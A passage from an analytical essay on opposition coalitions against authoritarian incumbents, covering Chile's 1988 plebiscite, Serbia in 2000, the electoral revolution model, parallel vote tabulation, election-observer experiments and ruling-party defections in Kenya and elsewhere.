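Pinochet could have won a single-round election between candidates with the same 43 percent. If other opposition candidates had taken 12 of the opposition's 54.71 points, the leading one would have finished behind him. On a yes-or-no ballot, his opponents could waste their votes only by staying at home or spoiling their papers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pinochet Loses by Big Margin in Chile* (1988) that Sergio Onofre Jarpa, who led the pro-government party National Renewal, complained that the opposition had an easier task because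 it did not have to present candidates or a platform.

The day after Chile's vote, Interior Minister Sergio Fernández suggested dividing the No total by the 16 parties behind it, which gave an average of 3.4 percent each. This is an absurd way to describe the result, but it gives some idea of how weak the opposition might have looked if every party had run alone.

The form of the ballot did not guarantee turnout, however. If just over one in five No voters had stayed at home, Pinochet would have won. The Latin American Studies Association's observers estimated that the Marxist parties represented at least a quarter of the population, so a boycott by the left could easily have been large enough to give him the victory. About 92 percent of adults registered, and 97.6 percent of registered voters cast ballots. The coalition's decision to take part was probably its most important contribution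 to the No victory.

The opposition also had to convince frightened people that voting No was safe and would not bring back the disorder of the early 1970s. From 5 September, each side had 15 minutes of free television time a day, in a late-night or early-morning slot. The No campaign used its time for cheerful advertisements about a reunited country. The government's advertisements warned of violence and reminded viewers of the Allende years. Fernández, who helped run the official campaign, later conceded that the No advertisements were technically better.

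The Latin American Studies Association's report partly credits the No broadcasts with winning over women and independent voters, among whom narrow Yes majorities turned into No majorities between June and September. But the first broadcast came three months after June, so some of these voters may have changed their minds before then. Other polling suggests that the government's warnings were out of date. In a September survey, only 7 percent of Chileans expressed serious fear of a No victory, and 18 percent thought it would mean a return to Popular Unity. More than two in five voters had been too young to vote before the coup. The economy mattered more to most people, and only 18 percent thought it was doing well, despite signs of recovery.

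Foreign money helped offset some of the government's advantages. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy programmes abroad, gave small grants to the No campaign and to a civic group, the Committee for Free Elections. It also administered most of a special $1 million appropriation from the US Congress. European donors were already supporting the opposition. In ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014), American diplomats recall that the US embassy built close contacts with the democratic Socialists and stopped repeating the right's criticisms of the opposition. This may have made the Socialists seem more respectable partners, but the Christian Democrats had already signed an agreement with them three years before.

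The plebiscite only postponed the question of who should lead the opposition. A few months later, observers from the Latin American Studies Association warned that divisions within the Christian Democrats were making it hard to choose a candidate for the 1989 election. The parties eventually chose Aylwin, who won.

### Why the junta accepted defeat

A majority would have been of little use if the government had refused to admit it. At 7.30 on the evening of the plebiscite, Deputy Interior Minister Alberto Cardemil announced a Yes lead from 79 of the country's 22,278 polling tables. The opposition had already counted more than half a million votes and was well ahead, and it released its own figures at nine. An hour later, Cardemil claimed that Yes was still winning, and state television switched to American comedies.

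According to the Latin American Studies Association's report, some officials planned to announce a false victory around midnight, call Pinochet's supporters into central Santiago, and withdraw the police and troops at the same time. They hoped a clash between his supporters and opponents would give them an excuse to declare a state of siege. The plan failed because General Jorge Zincke, who commanded the Santiago garrison, refused to withdraw his forces. Around midnight, Jarpa appeared on television beside Aylwin and acknowledged that No seemed to have won.

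At about one in the morning, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters the same thing on his way to meet Pinochet at the presidential palace. There he and the police commander, Rodolfo Stange, refused to sign a decree giving Pinochet emergency powers. They and the head of the navy insisted that the government admit defeat and follow the constitution. Cardemil announced a No lead soon after two.

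These commanders had several reasons to accept the result. They had promised to guarantee the vote, and at least two of the four members of the junta had opposed Pinochet's candidacy. When they nominated him, they had made clear that he would be responsible if he lost. Both the opposition's count and reports from their own forces showed a No victory, so they could not easily claim the result was uncertain. The armed forces also had little to lose from defeat. Pinochet would remain president until March 1990 and could command the army for years afterwards, and the constitution gave the military a continuing role in politics.

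The opposition's unity contributed to some of this. Four parties had collected enough signatures to register poll watchers for the polling tables, and those watchers sent in the results for the coalition's independent count, which later oppositions made a standard part of their campaigns. The parties also persuaded their supporters to stay home that night. The Latin American Studies Association's observers call the Communists' willingness to stay home too decisive, because it denied the hardliners a street battle. But the coalition did not create the commanders' doubts about Pinochet, and an equally united opposition might have failed against a junta that was prepared to cheat.

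### Serbia after Zajedno

Serbia's opposition leaders had repeatedly disappointed their voters by uniting and then falling out. Zajedno ("Together"), an alliance that included Vuk Drašković's Serbian Renewal Movement and Zoran Đinđić's Democratic Party, won local elections in Belgrade and other towns in November 1996. Milošević's government tried to steal the victory but gave way after a winter of protests. *Whither the Bulldozer?* (Cevallos 2001), a United States Institute of Peace report, recounts how news leaked during the protests that prominent opposition leaders had been meeting Milošević in secret. The leak damaged their standing in the alliance, which fell apart in 1997. Drašković's party then won nearly 20 percent of the vote in that year's Serbian parliamentary election, which Đinđić's party boycotted.

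Several parties tried again in June 1998 with the Alliance for Change, but it broke down in late 1999. Milošević had meanwhile brought Drašković and the far-right leader Vojislav Šešelj into government as deputy prime ministers, so two of his strongest rivals shared responsibility for his rule during the Kosovo war. Đinđić took refuge in Montenegro during the NATO bombing of 1999, which many Serbs held against him. By the end of the war, the public was angry with both the government and the opposition.

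Students had founded a different kind of organisation, Otpor ("Resistance"), in October 1998. It had no public leader for Milošević to arrest or win over. Its leadership was secret and seldom met in full, and local branches acted largely on their own. Otpor used posters, street theatre and jokes to make people less afraid of the government. The police beat and arrested its activists, many of them very young, and this brought in more recruits. It eventually claimed over 70,000 members.

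Otpor used its popularity to press the parties to work together. Its activists spent many hours lobbying party leaders, and some belonged to the parties or their youth wings and could also apply pressure from inside. At Otpor's rallies, which were much larger than the parties' own, students pushed the politicians onto the stage together. If a leader then left an alliance, the voters he needed would see it.

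It is hard to say how much this pressure achieved. Cevallos relied heavily on interviews with activists and opposition politicians, who had reason to emphasise their own part. The Alliance for Change also collapsed while Otpor was growing rapidly. Otpor may have made breaking up an alliance more embarrassing, but most of the parties came together only when there was an election and evidence that the opposition could win it.

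### Choosing Koštunica

On 27 July 2000, Milošević called early elections for 24 September, believing that the opposition was too divided to recover in time. According to the International Crisis Group's *Yugoslavia's Presidential Election* (2000), he expected to face either an elderly former central banker or one of the usual rivals, Đinđić or Drašković, whom he could portray as a servant of NATO. Surveys funded by foreign organisations showed that a united opposition could beat him, but also that voters distrusted both of its best-known leaders.

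The opposition's strategists tested several names in further polls and settled on Vojislav Koštunica, a constitutional lawyer who led the small Democratic Party of Serbia. He had never belonged to the Communist Party or negotiated with Milošević for a post. He still drove a battered Yugo and lived in a modest apartment. He was a committed nationalist who had condemned the NATO bombing and rejected the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, so government propaganda about Western agents did not work well against him. Đinđić said openly that he himself was too pro-European for most Serbs at the time.

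The other leaders probably also found Koštunica easier to trust than a more powerful politician, because he led a small party and promised to serve only a year before holding new elections. Nobody could enforce that promise, but a president without a large party of his own would need his partners' support, and ambitious leaders such as Đinđić could expect another chance soon.

On 6 August, 18 parties and an independent trade union formed the Democratic Opposition of Serbia (DOS) behind Koštunica. They included nationalists, liberals and parties representing minorities, and they adopted a common programme of economic and political reforms. Some had serious doubts about him. Nenad Čanak, who led a party in the northern province of Vojvodina, told crowds to "hold your nose and vote for Kostunica."

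Drašković's party stayed out of the coalition. Two days before the coalition formed, the party's main board had voted 115 to 4 to run its own candidate, and it nominated Vojislav Mihailović, the mayor of Belgrade. RFE/RL (2000) reported that 15 other opposition parties had warned that two candidates would probably let Milošević win. The sides also disagreed over local elections. Drašković wanted 60 percent of the places on joint lists, in line with his party's results in 1996, but DOS would offer only 30 percent.

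Many local politicians ignored their leaders. Drašković's spokesman said that his party and DOS had formed alliances in about 20 towns, though a vice-president of Đinđić's party denied that these were formal coalitions. In at least half a dozen towns, officials of Drašković's party resigned or lost their posts over its refusal to cooperate. Đinđić's party also dismissed its leaders in Kragujevac for running with Drašković's supporters.

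Koštunica won 2,470,304 votes in the final official count, or 51.7 percent of valid votes, to Milošević's 1,826,799 (38.2 percent). Šešelj's party, although in government with Milošević, had run its own candidate, who took 6 percent. Mihailović and a minor candidate shared the remaining 4 percent. Most people who had voted for Drašković's party three years earlier had evidently deserted it, and it won no seats in the Serbian parliament that December. Drašković's refusal could still have deprived Koštunica of his first-round majority if Mihailović had taken just 2 more points from him.

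### From 24 September to 5 October

At first, the electoral commission gave Koštunica just under half of the vote and called a runoff. DOS, whose own count showed that he had already won, refused to take part. This tested its unity, because some of the partners might have been tempted by a runoff that he looked likely to win. But a runoff would also have given Milošević two more weeks and another vote to manipulate.

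DOS called a general strike. Schools and public transport closed, and miners at Kolubara, long a source of support for the ruling party, stopped work. The opposition planned the protests to keep the police busy in different places. When the police went to Kolubara, for example, fewer were available in Belgrade, where drivers blocked major junctions by pretending their cars had broken down.

Opposition leaders had also spent many hours with senior police and army officers, seeking promises not to use violence against peaceful crowds. On 5 October, a huge crowd, much of it from outside Belgrade, broke into the federal parliament with the help of a farmer's bulldozer and then took over the state television station. Key police and army units refused to fire. Milošević conceded the next day.

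The movement is famous for nonviolence, but Velimir Ilić, the mayor of Čačak, came to the capital with about 1,000 armed men, many of whom had served in the police or army during the Yugoslav wars. Police commanders therefore had to consider a possible battle as well as the moral difficulty of shooting civilians. They also knew that Koštunica had won the vote and had promised not to take revenge on officials or send Milošević to The Hague. Cevallos describes them as unsure which side would win, and the coalition's size may have helped them decide.

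### Unity among the other causes

Milošević had lost wars, and his people had lived through years of sanctions, inflation and poverty. These explain why so many Serbs wanted a change, but they cannot fully explain what happened in the summer of 2000, because the war had been over for a year and living standards had not suddenly collapsed. In earlier polls, half of voters were undecided about the presidency. By mid-September, after DOS had chosen its candidate, most of the more reliable polls gave Koštunica about 43 percent and Milošević 25, with nearly half as many voters undecided. (They underestimated Milošević, who officially won 38 percent.)

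The International Crisis Group's account of this change is useful because it appeared five days before the vote, when its analysts still expected Milošević to cling to power. They also admitted that they had not predicted the opposition's recovery. But Koštunica was nominated at the same time as the parties agreed to unite, so the polls cannot show how much of the opposition's support came from its unity and how much from his reputation for honesty. Some voters would also have chosen a side anyway as the election approached.

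Serbia's own history suggests that unity was not enough. In the federal parliamentary election of November 1996, Zajedno won only 24 percent of the vote and Milošević's coalition won 45. In the 2000 federal parliamentary election, DOS won 44 percent and Milošević's list won 33. Zajedno did much worse than DOS even though it included Drašković's party, which DOS did not. Between the two elections, Milošević had lost control of Kosovo, the economy had deteriorated further, Otpor had formed, and the opposition had found a better candidate.

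Most reports put American aid to Serbia's democratic opposition at around $25 million. It is difficult to separate the effect of this aid from that of unity, because some of the money helped the opposition unite. Foreign donors paid for polls that showed the parties what they could gain by uniting and which leaders would lose them votes. They also supported Otpor, independent media and the training of election monitors. Cevallos concludes that Serbian organisations were mainly responsible for what happened, which seems fair, since no outside donor could have made miners strike or police disobey orders. But without the polls, the parties might have chosen one of the leaders Milošević had hoped to face.

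Van de Walle's tipping game fits Serbia better than Chile. In Serbia, evidence that Milošević could lose came first, and the coalition followed. Rivalries inside the government were also visible before the vote and worsened once Koštunica pulled ahead. Chile's parties had first united in 1985, when Pinochet looked vulnerable, and achieved nothing. They tried again in February 1988, when the economy was recovering and most people expected him to win easily, so the expectation of victory can hardly have been their main reason. The plebiscite had a fixed rule and an approaching date, and nobody had to give up a candidacy to join.

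Unity also mattered for different reasons in the two countries. In Chile, every No vote counted toward the same total whether or not party leaders cooperated, so the coalition mattered mainly for bringing people to the polls, checking the count and keeping the streets quiet. In Serbia, unity prevented several opposition candidates from competing seriously for the same votes. But the electoral law provided for a runoff, so even a divided opposition might have put one challenger into the second round and won there. Mihailović had said that he would support Koštunica against Milošević in a runoff. Agreeing on Koštunica early made it possible to win in the first round and gave the strikers a single result to defend. It is impossible to know from one election whether a divided opposition would have lost.

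Serbia's opposition in 2000 may not count as united. Under Donno's rule that every major party must join the coalition, Serbia would count as a victory for a divided opposition, because Drašković's party, the largest in the opposition when DOS formed, stayed out.

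## Independent counts, observers and protest: the electoral revolution model

Chile's opposition in 1988 and Serbia's in 2000 won with many of the same methods, including voter drives, an independent count and preparations for a false official result. In *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions*, Bunce and Wolchik (2006) argue that activists combined these methods into a model that others could copy. They trace the model to the Philippines in 1986 and to Chile, and its postcommunist form to Serbia, Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia between 1996 and 1998. By their count, oppositions had removed authoritarian leaders this way in eight postcommunist countries by 2006, or 40 percent of those where it might have happened.

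In the electoral revolution model, opposition parties first form a coalition, usually behind one candidate or list. They work with civic groups and youth movements to register voters and press for fairer electoral commissions. They then campaign across the country to persuade people that the government can lose, because many who dislike it also see its opponents as quarrelsome and hopeless. On election day, volunteers watch the voting and collect results from polling stations. The opposition publishes its own figures early and calls its supporters onto the streets if the government announces a false result.

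A coalition can prevent a split vote, but if officials are willing to change the totals, it also needs independent counts, observers and protest. When an opposition combines all of these and wins, the victory is weak evidence that unity helped, since a good campaign might have raised turnout without an alliance.

### Four victories and five failures

Slovakia's opposition parties governed together briefly in 1994 but failed to cooperate in that year's election, and Vladimír Mečiar returned as prime minister. At the end of 1997, opposition leaders met American diplomats and democracy organisations at Vienna airport to plan for the next election. The OK98 campaign then registered voters and urged them to vote. Mečiar's party still came first in 1998, with 27 percent of the vote, but four opposition groups won 93 of the 150 seats and formed a government. One of the four was an alliance of five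 parties, and the other three had run separately, which did them little harm under proportional representation.

In Croatia, President Franjo Tuđman, who had led the ruling party since independence, died in December 1999. The opposition ran as two alliances in the parliamentary election a few weeks later and then governed together. It did not unite for the presidential election, which Bunce and Wolchik use in their later comparison. The ruling party was weak enough to lose to a divided opposition, and its candidate came third behind two opposition politicians, Stjepan Mesić and Dražen Budiša, who went to a runoff.

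Georgia's main opposition leaders ran competing lists in the parliamentary election of 2 November 2003 and joined forces only after the vote. The official results put President Eduard Shevardnadze's bloc first and gave Mikheil Saakashvili's National Movement 18 percent. A count by a Georgian monitoring group, the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, put the National Movement first with just over 26 percent. Protests grew after especially suspicious results arrived from the region of Ajaria, according to Tucker's *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions*. On 22 November, Saakashvili led protesters into parliament with a rose in his hand, and Shevardnadze resigned the next day.

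Ukraine came closest to the full model. Yulia Tymoshenko stood aside for Viktor Yushchenko before the 2004 presidential election, though the Socialist leader ran against him in the first round and endorsed him afterwards. Yushchenko and the government's candidate, Viktor Yanukovych, each won between 39 and 40 percent in that round. The electoral commission then declared Yanukovych the winner of the runoff by 49.5 percent to 46.6, although Yushchenko had led in exit polls by 52 to 43. Yushchenko's supporters camped in central Kyiv in freezing weather until the Supreme Court ordered a new runoff. He won it by 52.0 to 44.2, with more than 12,000 international observers present.

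These four oppositions were united to very different degrees, so counting all four cases as victories for a coalition behind one candidate would be misleading. Bunce and Wolchik, in *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries* (2011), use more than 200 interviews to compare eleven elections. Incumbents lost power after six of them: the four just described, Serbia in 2000 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Incumbents or their chosen successors stayed in power after the other five, in Armenia in 2003 and 2008, Azerbaijan in 2003 and 2005, and Belarus in 2006. Yet oppositions in those three countries had also formed coalitions, and large protests had followed rigged elections.

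Coalitions and protests therefore cannot explain the difference by themselves. In *Democratization by Elections?*, Bunce and Wolchik compare 14 attempts between 1996 and 2009, eight of them successful. They conclude that the most telling factors were the regime's vulnerability and how the opposition implemented the model. But it is hard to judge implementation fairly once the result is known. In 2006 they blamed the failure in Azerbaijan partly on a divided opposition and sporadic protests, but their book lists Azerbaijan among the countries that had coalitions and large protests. All 14 cases were serious challenges, so an average opposition that copied the model could not expect the same success rate.

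### Counting a sample or counting everything

Parallel vote tabulation uses the counts recorded at polling stations to estimate or check the result independently. In the quicker version, observers report from a random sample of stations. Suppose a country has 10,000 stations of equal size, and the opposition's share of the vote varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points. Observers at 400 randomly chosen stations wait for the ballots to be counted, then phone in the figures.

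The standard error of their average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another, is 15 ÷ √400, or 0.75 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 1.5 points. If the opposition averages 54 percent in the sample, its share of all the votes counted at polling stations is very likely between 52.5 and 55.5 percent. A sample of 400 would be almost as precise in a country with 50,000 stations. To halve the margin, the organisers would need four times as many stations, or 1,600.

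A poll of 400 randomly chosen voters would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The sample of polling stations is more precise because each observer reports hundreds of ballots, but a sample result of 51 to 49 still does not establish who won. With two candidates, every point one gains is a point the other loses, so the margin of error on the lead is 3 points, twice the margin on each candidate's share.

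Missing reports can distort an independent count more than sampling error does. Suppose 360 of the 400 observers report an average of 52 percent for the opposition, but police expel the other 40 from government strongholds where the opposition averaged only 22 percent. The full sample would have averaged 49 percent, so the organisers would announce a victory that the station counts did not support. Recruiting more observers in friendly cities would not correct the mistake.

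In the slower version, the opposition tries to collect the tally sheet, the signed record of the count, from every station. A complete set has no sampling error, can reveal where officials changed the figures, and can be published for anyone to add up. Collecting it takes far more people. Serbia's coalition had 25,000 monitors and claimed victory with 97.5 percent of the ballots counted. If a party obtains only 70 percent of the sheets, mostly from places where it is well organised, its total may be less accurate than a random sample of 400 sheets.

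Both methods start with the figures recorded at polling stations, so they are good at detecting when officials alter totals later. They will not detect fake ballots that officials put in the box before the count, or votes that people cast out of fear. Exit polls, like those in Ukraine, can reveal some of this fraud because pollsters ask voters directly, but frightened voters may lie or refuse to answer.

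An independent count also gives people inside the government information they may not otherwise get. Pop-Eleches and Robertson argue in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* (2015) that elections change politics when they reveal something new about the strength of each side. In Serbia, they write, key members of the elite began to defect only after the opposition had presented its count. But officials who already know they lost may stay, as Venezuela's did in 2024 after the opposition published most of the tally sheets.

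### What observers prevent, and what they move elsewhere

Observers may prevent fraud as well as record it. This effect is hard to measure by comparing ordinary elections, because observers often choose the polling stations where they expect trouble. Several researchers have avoided this problem by assigning observers at random.

*Field Experiment Estimate of Electoral Fraud in Russian Parliamentary Elections* (Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Moscow in December 2011, in which a civic group sent trained observers to 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of 3,164. The ruling party, United Russia, officially won about 47 percent of the vote at stations without these observers and 36 percent at stations with them. The 11-point difference probably underestimates the fraud, since some cheating may have continued in front of the observers. The estimate applies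 only to Moscow, and fraud elsewhere in Russia may have been more or less severe.

The experiment revealed far more fraud than it prevented. The observers covered only 5 percent of polling stations, so a fall of 11 points there would have lowered United Russia's citywide result by about half a point.

In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, Callen and Long tested a way to monitor the count instead of the voting, which they describe in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015). Officials at randomly selected polling centres received a letter warning that researchers would photograph the posted results and compare them with the official figures. The letters reduced the theft of election materials by about 60 percent and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25 percent.

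Party workers can also respond by cheating somewhere else. Suppose officials would add 10 fake votes at every station if nobody were watching. Observers at half the stations reduce this to 4 at those stations, but half of the prevented fraud moves to the other stations, where it rises to 13. The average across all stations falls only from 10 to 8.5, but someone comparing the two groups could conclude that observers prevent 9 fake votes per station.

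Ichino and Schündeln measured this displacement during Ghana's 2008 voter registration by assigning observers at random in two stages (*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, 2012). They first chose which constituencies would have observers, then which areas within them. Constituencies without observers served as the baseline. Within the observed constituencies, registration grew by about one-sixth less in areas with observers than in those without. Some of the missing registrations appeared to have moved to nearby areas.

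In *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2019), a study of Ghana's 2012 elections, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. But party workers moved fraud to unwatched stations in areas where one party dominated, and moved violence to them where the parties were more evenly matched. Relocating fraud, unlike violence, apparently required a strong local organisation.

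Displacement probably had little effect on the estimate in Moscow. Even if all the prevented fraud had moved to the other 95 percent of stations, it would have raised United Russia's share there by only about half a point. Displacement is a bigger problem for a civic group that hopes to protect a whole election with a few hundred observers. It is also a reason for the organisers of a sample count to keep their list of stations secret, since officials who know the list can behave well at those 400 stations and cheat at the rest.

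### Why people protest when they do

People who hate a government may put up with it for years. Tucker explains this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if enough people acted, but each person has good reason to let others take the risk. For example, someone who refuses to pay a policeman a bribe faces him alone and has almost no chance of making the government less corrupt.

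A stolen election gives many people the same grievance on the same day. If the police can arrest 500 people in a night, each person in a crowd of 1,000 has a one in two chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 100,000 the chance is one in 200. People also have more to gain from protesting than from refusing a bribe, because a successful protest can change who governs. They cannot wait long, since the false winner will soon take office.

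This reasoning applies to what Tucker calls major fraud, meaning fraud that people believe changed who won. If everyone thinks the government would have won anyway, correcting the count would only reduce its majority. An independent count can therefore help start a protest by showing that the fraud decided the result. Little, Tucker and LaGatta use a formal model to argue that election rules may be enforceable only with monitoring.

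A coalition helps too, because people are more likely to act together when party leaders give them the same result to defend and the same place to gather. But, as Tucker acknowledges, people may still be tempted to let others protest, even after fraud. Once 100,000 people are in the square, one more makes little difference, and staying home may be more comfortable. In Kyiv, some of Yushchenko's supporters held back for the first few days to see whether the police would shoot.

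Most post-election protests do not produce a revolution. Hafner-Burton, Hyde and Jablonski (2018), in *Surviving Elections*, counted more than 300 such protests worldwide between 1960 and 2010. In their analysis of elections from 1981 to 2004, governments that used violence before the vote were more likely to win, but also more likely to face mass protests afterwards. These protests made it more likely that the leader would resign, face a coup or have to hold new elections, and violence against the protesters did not reduce that risk. However, threatened governments may be more likely to use violence, so some of these leaders might have fallen anyway.

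### Weak governments or skilful oppositions?

Journalists called the upheavals in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan "color revolutions". Way (2008) argues in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* that government weakness explains them better than opposition skill. Close ties to the West made authoritarian rule harder to maintain in central and southeastern Europe. In most of the former Soviet Union, where those ties were weaker, a ruler's survival depended more on resources at home. He was safer if he had a well-established ruling party, security forces that had won a major war, or control over the country's wealth.

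Way's comparisons make a strong case against technique as the main explanation:

| Election | What the opposition did | What the government had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia 2003 | Held fairly small protests | Police without pay for three months | President resigned |
| Kyrgyzstan 2005 | Followed the model less closely than Belarus's opposition did | Badly underpaid police | President fled |
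| Belarus 2006 | United behind one candidate, built a youth movement and set up protest tents | Control of about 80 percent of the economy | President stayed |
| Armenia 2008 | Copied Georgia's opposition | Security forces that had won a war | Government stayed |

Belarus is an especially difficult case for the view that the right methods are enough. The main opposition leaders put aside their ambitions and backed Alyaksandr Milinkevich against President Lukashenko. Activists from Serbia, Slovakia and Ukraine advised them, but large-scale support never appeared. Most of the activists Way met had no job or lived from small trade, because the state employed so many people that those who opposed it could lose their livelihood. If Lukashenko had majority support, a perfect independent count would still have shown him winning, though by a smaller margin.

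The size of protests is also a poor predictor of success. In Armenia in 1996, between 100,000 and 200,000 people protested against a rigged election, and the government sealed off the capital and arrested 250 opposition leaders. Way puts the Georgian crowds that brought down Shevardnadze in the tens of thousands. Tucker puts them above 100,000, so the difference in size may be smaller than Way's figure suggests, but Armenia's government survived protests that Georgia's might not have.

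In *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009), Bunce and Wolchik reply that Way overlooks how long weak governments can last. They agree that some regimes are more vulnerable than others, but credit the defeats to united oppositions, cooperation with civic groups and foreign organisations, ambitious campaigns and vote monitoring. These factors persuaded people to vote for the opposition instead of staying home, and tipped very close elections in Ukraine, Serbia and Slovakia. Their book adds that incumbents had often won earlier elections in the same countries under similar conditions.

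Comparing earlier and later elections in one country is more convincing than comparing Georgia with Belarus, but conditions rarely stay the same between elections. In Ukraine, President Kuchma's approval rating fell to single digits after secret recordings linked him to corruption and illegal arms sales, and many of his allies joined the opposition. Yushchenko also won the new runoff by nearly 8 points, a wider margin than Bunce and Wolchik's reply suggests. To have decided the result, the campaign would have had to either bring out about 8 percent of those who voted or persuade nearly 4 percent to switch from Yanukovych. Either is possible, but it would be a large effect.

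After privatisation, Ukraine's opposition could also raise money from business, as Kibaki's coalition had in Kenya. Wealthy business owners helped Yushchenko raise an estimated $100 million or more, which paid for campaign offices, transport for observers, thousands of video cameras, and the tents and kitchens in central Kyiv. Belarus's opposition had almost no domestic donors. A study that compared only the two campaigns might credit Ukraine's activists with advantages that came from this funding.

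In his reply, Way accepts that chance events and opposition efforts mattered and says the debate is about how much weight to give them, so the two sides are fairly close. The evidence fits the view that good methods help against a vulnerable government and achieve little against a strong one, but it comes from too few elections to show how much they help.

Way's theory has had a mixed record since 2008, when he named Armenia and Belarus as particularly vulnerable because their rulers lacked strong parties. Mass protests forced out Armenia's leader, Serzh Sargsyan, in 2018, but they did not follow a stolen election. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko survived protests in 2020 that were much larger than those in 2006.

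### Imitation, and how governments learned

Way also doubts that copying explains why so many governments fell within a few years. If several cars stop at the same petrol station, he writes, the drivers probably need fuel and are not imitating one another. Elections and protest were the obvious methods for any opposition that did not want a war, and Georgia's and Ukraine's governments fell after regularly scheduled elections.

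Beissinger (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, answers that weak governments alone cannot explain why the revolutions took such similar forms in very different countries, why so many attempts came so close together, or how people came to mobilise at a particular moment. Direct evidence of copying supports him. Ukrainian and Georgian activists trained in Serbia, and protesters in Georgia carried a Serbian slogan, "Gotov je" ("He is finished"). This evidence shows where the methods came from, but not that the governments would have survived without them.

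Imitation can become less effective as it spreads. Bunce and Wolchik draw on Beissinger's study of nationalist protest in the Soviet Union, in which the first movements had few examples to follow but favourable conditions at home. Their many successes encouraged later movements to act even where conditions were worse and they had prepared less. The governments facing these later movements had seen the same events and knew what to expect. Way reviews research describing how rulers in Belarus and Russia obstructed election observers and increased repression after the early revolutions.

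Learning does not always save a ruler. Kuchma studied Shevardnadze's fall carefully and still lost control of his succession a year later. The later failures could have occurred even if no government had learned anything. If the weakest governments fall first, those that remain are stronger on average, and the same methods will succeed less often. Researchers would have to compare how individual governments treated observers, youth groups and opposition donors before and after a neighbour fell to separate learning from this effect.

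## Ruling-party defectors: Kenya 2002 and Malaysia 2018

Several leaders of the electoral revolutions had served the governments they brought down. Mikheil Saakashvili had been Shevardnadze's justice minister, and Viktor Yushchenko had been Kuchma's prime minister. In Kenya in 2002 and Malaysia in 2018, parties that had governed since independence lost to alliances that included their own former ministers. In such cases, it is hard to tell whether the opposition won because it united or because the government split.

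### What a defector brings

Votes are the easiest of a defector's contributions to measure. Suppose the government has 52 percent of the vote and a united opposition has 48, and a regional leader in the ruling party can take 5 points with him when he leaves. If he joins the opposition, it leads by 53 to 47. If he runs alone, the opposition still leads, but only by 48 to 47, and a little fraud could reverse the result.

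Defectors may also bring donors, local organisers and knowledge of how the ruling party runs its elections, such as which officials alter the results. Their departure can start van de Walle's tipping game, because a minister who gives up his salary and official car evidently thinks the government may lose.

*Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* (Reuter and Gandhi 2010) examines when politicians take this risk, using 227 elections for chief executive held between 1946 and 2004 in dictatorships with a dominant party. A party qualified as dominant if it was well established and held more than half the seats, so some of these regimes would count as competitive under Brownlee's 75 percent rule. Defections were more likely when national income was falling, which gives an ambitious insider a popular complaint to campaign on. A country's wealth made no clear difference.

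In Zimbabwe in 2008, Simba Makoni, a former finance minister, broke with President Robert Mugabe's party and ran against him. A few months earlier, the currency had fallen to about four million to the US dollar. Official results gave the main opposition candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, 48 percent, Mugabe 43 and Makoni 8. If Makoni had joined Tsvangirai and brought even a third of those votes, Tsvangirai would have won without a runoff. Instead, Tsvangirai withdrew from the runoff after attacks on his supporters, and Mugabe stayed in office.

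Their other case is Turkey, where politicians who left the ruling Democratic Party in 1955 founded the Freedom Party. It won 3.7 percent of the vote and four seats in the 1957 election, then merged with the main opposition party. Reuter and Gandhi acknowledge that the government's growing authoritarianism, as well as the economic crisis, may have driven these politicians to leave.

In a separate analysis, they found that defections make a dominant party more likely to lose power. How much the defectors contribute is still unclear, because a recession could cause both the defection and the defeat. Their measure also leaves out people whom the party expelled. That is sensible in a study of why politicians choose to leave, but it excludes some very damaging departures, such as Anwar Ibrahim's. He became the leading figure in Malaysia's opposition after Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad dismissed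 him as his deputy in 1998.

### Why chosen successors lose more often

Ruling parties may also split when a long-serving president retires and picks a successor. The disappointed candidates no longer have his retirement to wait for. In the 90 presidential elections that Baturo studied, sitting presidents won an average of 69 percent of the vote in the first or only round, while candidates who ran in their place averaged 50 percent. After he adjusted for differences such as economic growth and the previous vote, the gap was about 8 points.

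He estimates that a president's absence from the ballot raises the chance of a liberalizing outcome by 35 percentage points in an otherwise average election, but by only 13 points where there is a hegemonic party. A strong party can assure its members that their careers will continue under the next leader. An early start also helps the successor. Vladimir Putin became Russia's prime minister in 1999 and acting president three months before the 2000 election, so he ran with most of the advantages of an incumbent.

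Some of the difference may come from the kind of president who retires. The average civil liberties rating was 4.2 before elections in which a successor ran, compared with 5.1 (less free) where the president ran again. Baturo's main models adjust for this, but a president who obeys a term limit may also be less willing to steal an election for his successor. Deaths in office would be a better test, since they have little to do with a government's popularity, but only four of the 23 departures in the data were deaths, and 12 were due to term limits.

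Zambia's 2001 election is hard to reconcile with Baturo's claim that ruling elites stayed united in all eight elections that successors won. His own account of Zambia describes a severe split. Two former vice-presidents ran against the ruling party's candidate, Levy Mwanawasa, who had also been vice-president. The party lost a great many votes, but Mwanawasa still won with 29 percent because no single rival gained enough of them. The leading opposition candidate finished two points behind him, and the two defectors took about 21 percent between them.

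### Moi's two minority victories

Senior politicians had left Kenya's government before 2002. President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties in 1991, under pressure at home and from foreign donors. Mwai Kibaki, his vice-president for ten years, left the Kenya African National Union (KANU) and founded the Democratic Party. Kenneth Matiba, a former minister, led another party. In the 1992 election Matiba, Kibaki and the veteran opposition leader Oginga Odinga split the opposition vote, and Moi kept the presidency with 36 percent.

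Moi won again in 1997 with 40 percent of the vote. Kibaki took 31 percent, Odinga's son Raila 11, and Kijana Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu about 8 each. According to ElectionGuide, an online election database, a presidential candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least 25 percent in five of the country's eight provincial areas to win. This rule favoured Moi, whose party had support across much of the country, over rivals whose votes were concentrated in one or two regions.

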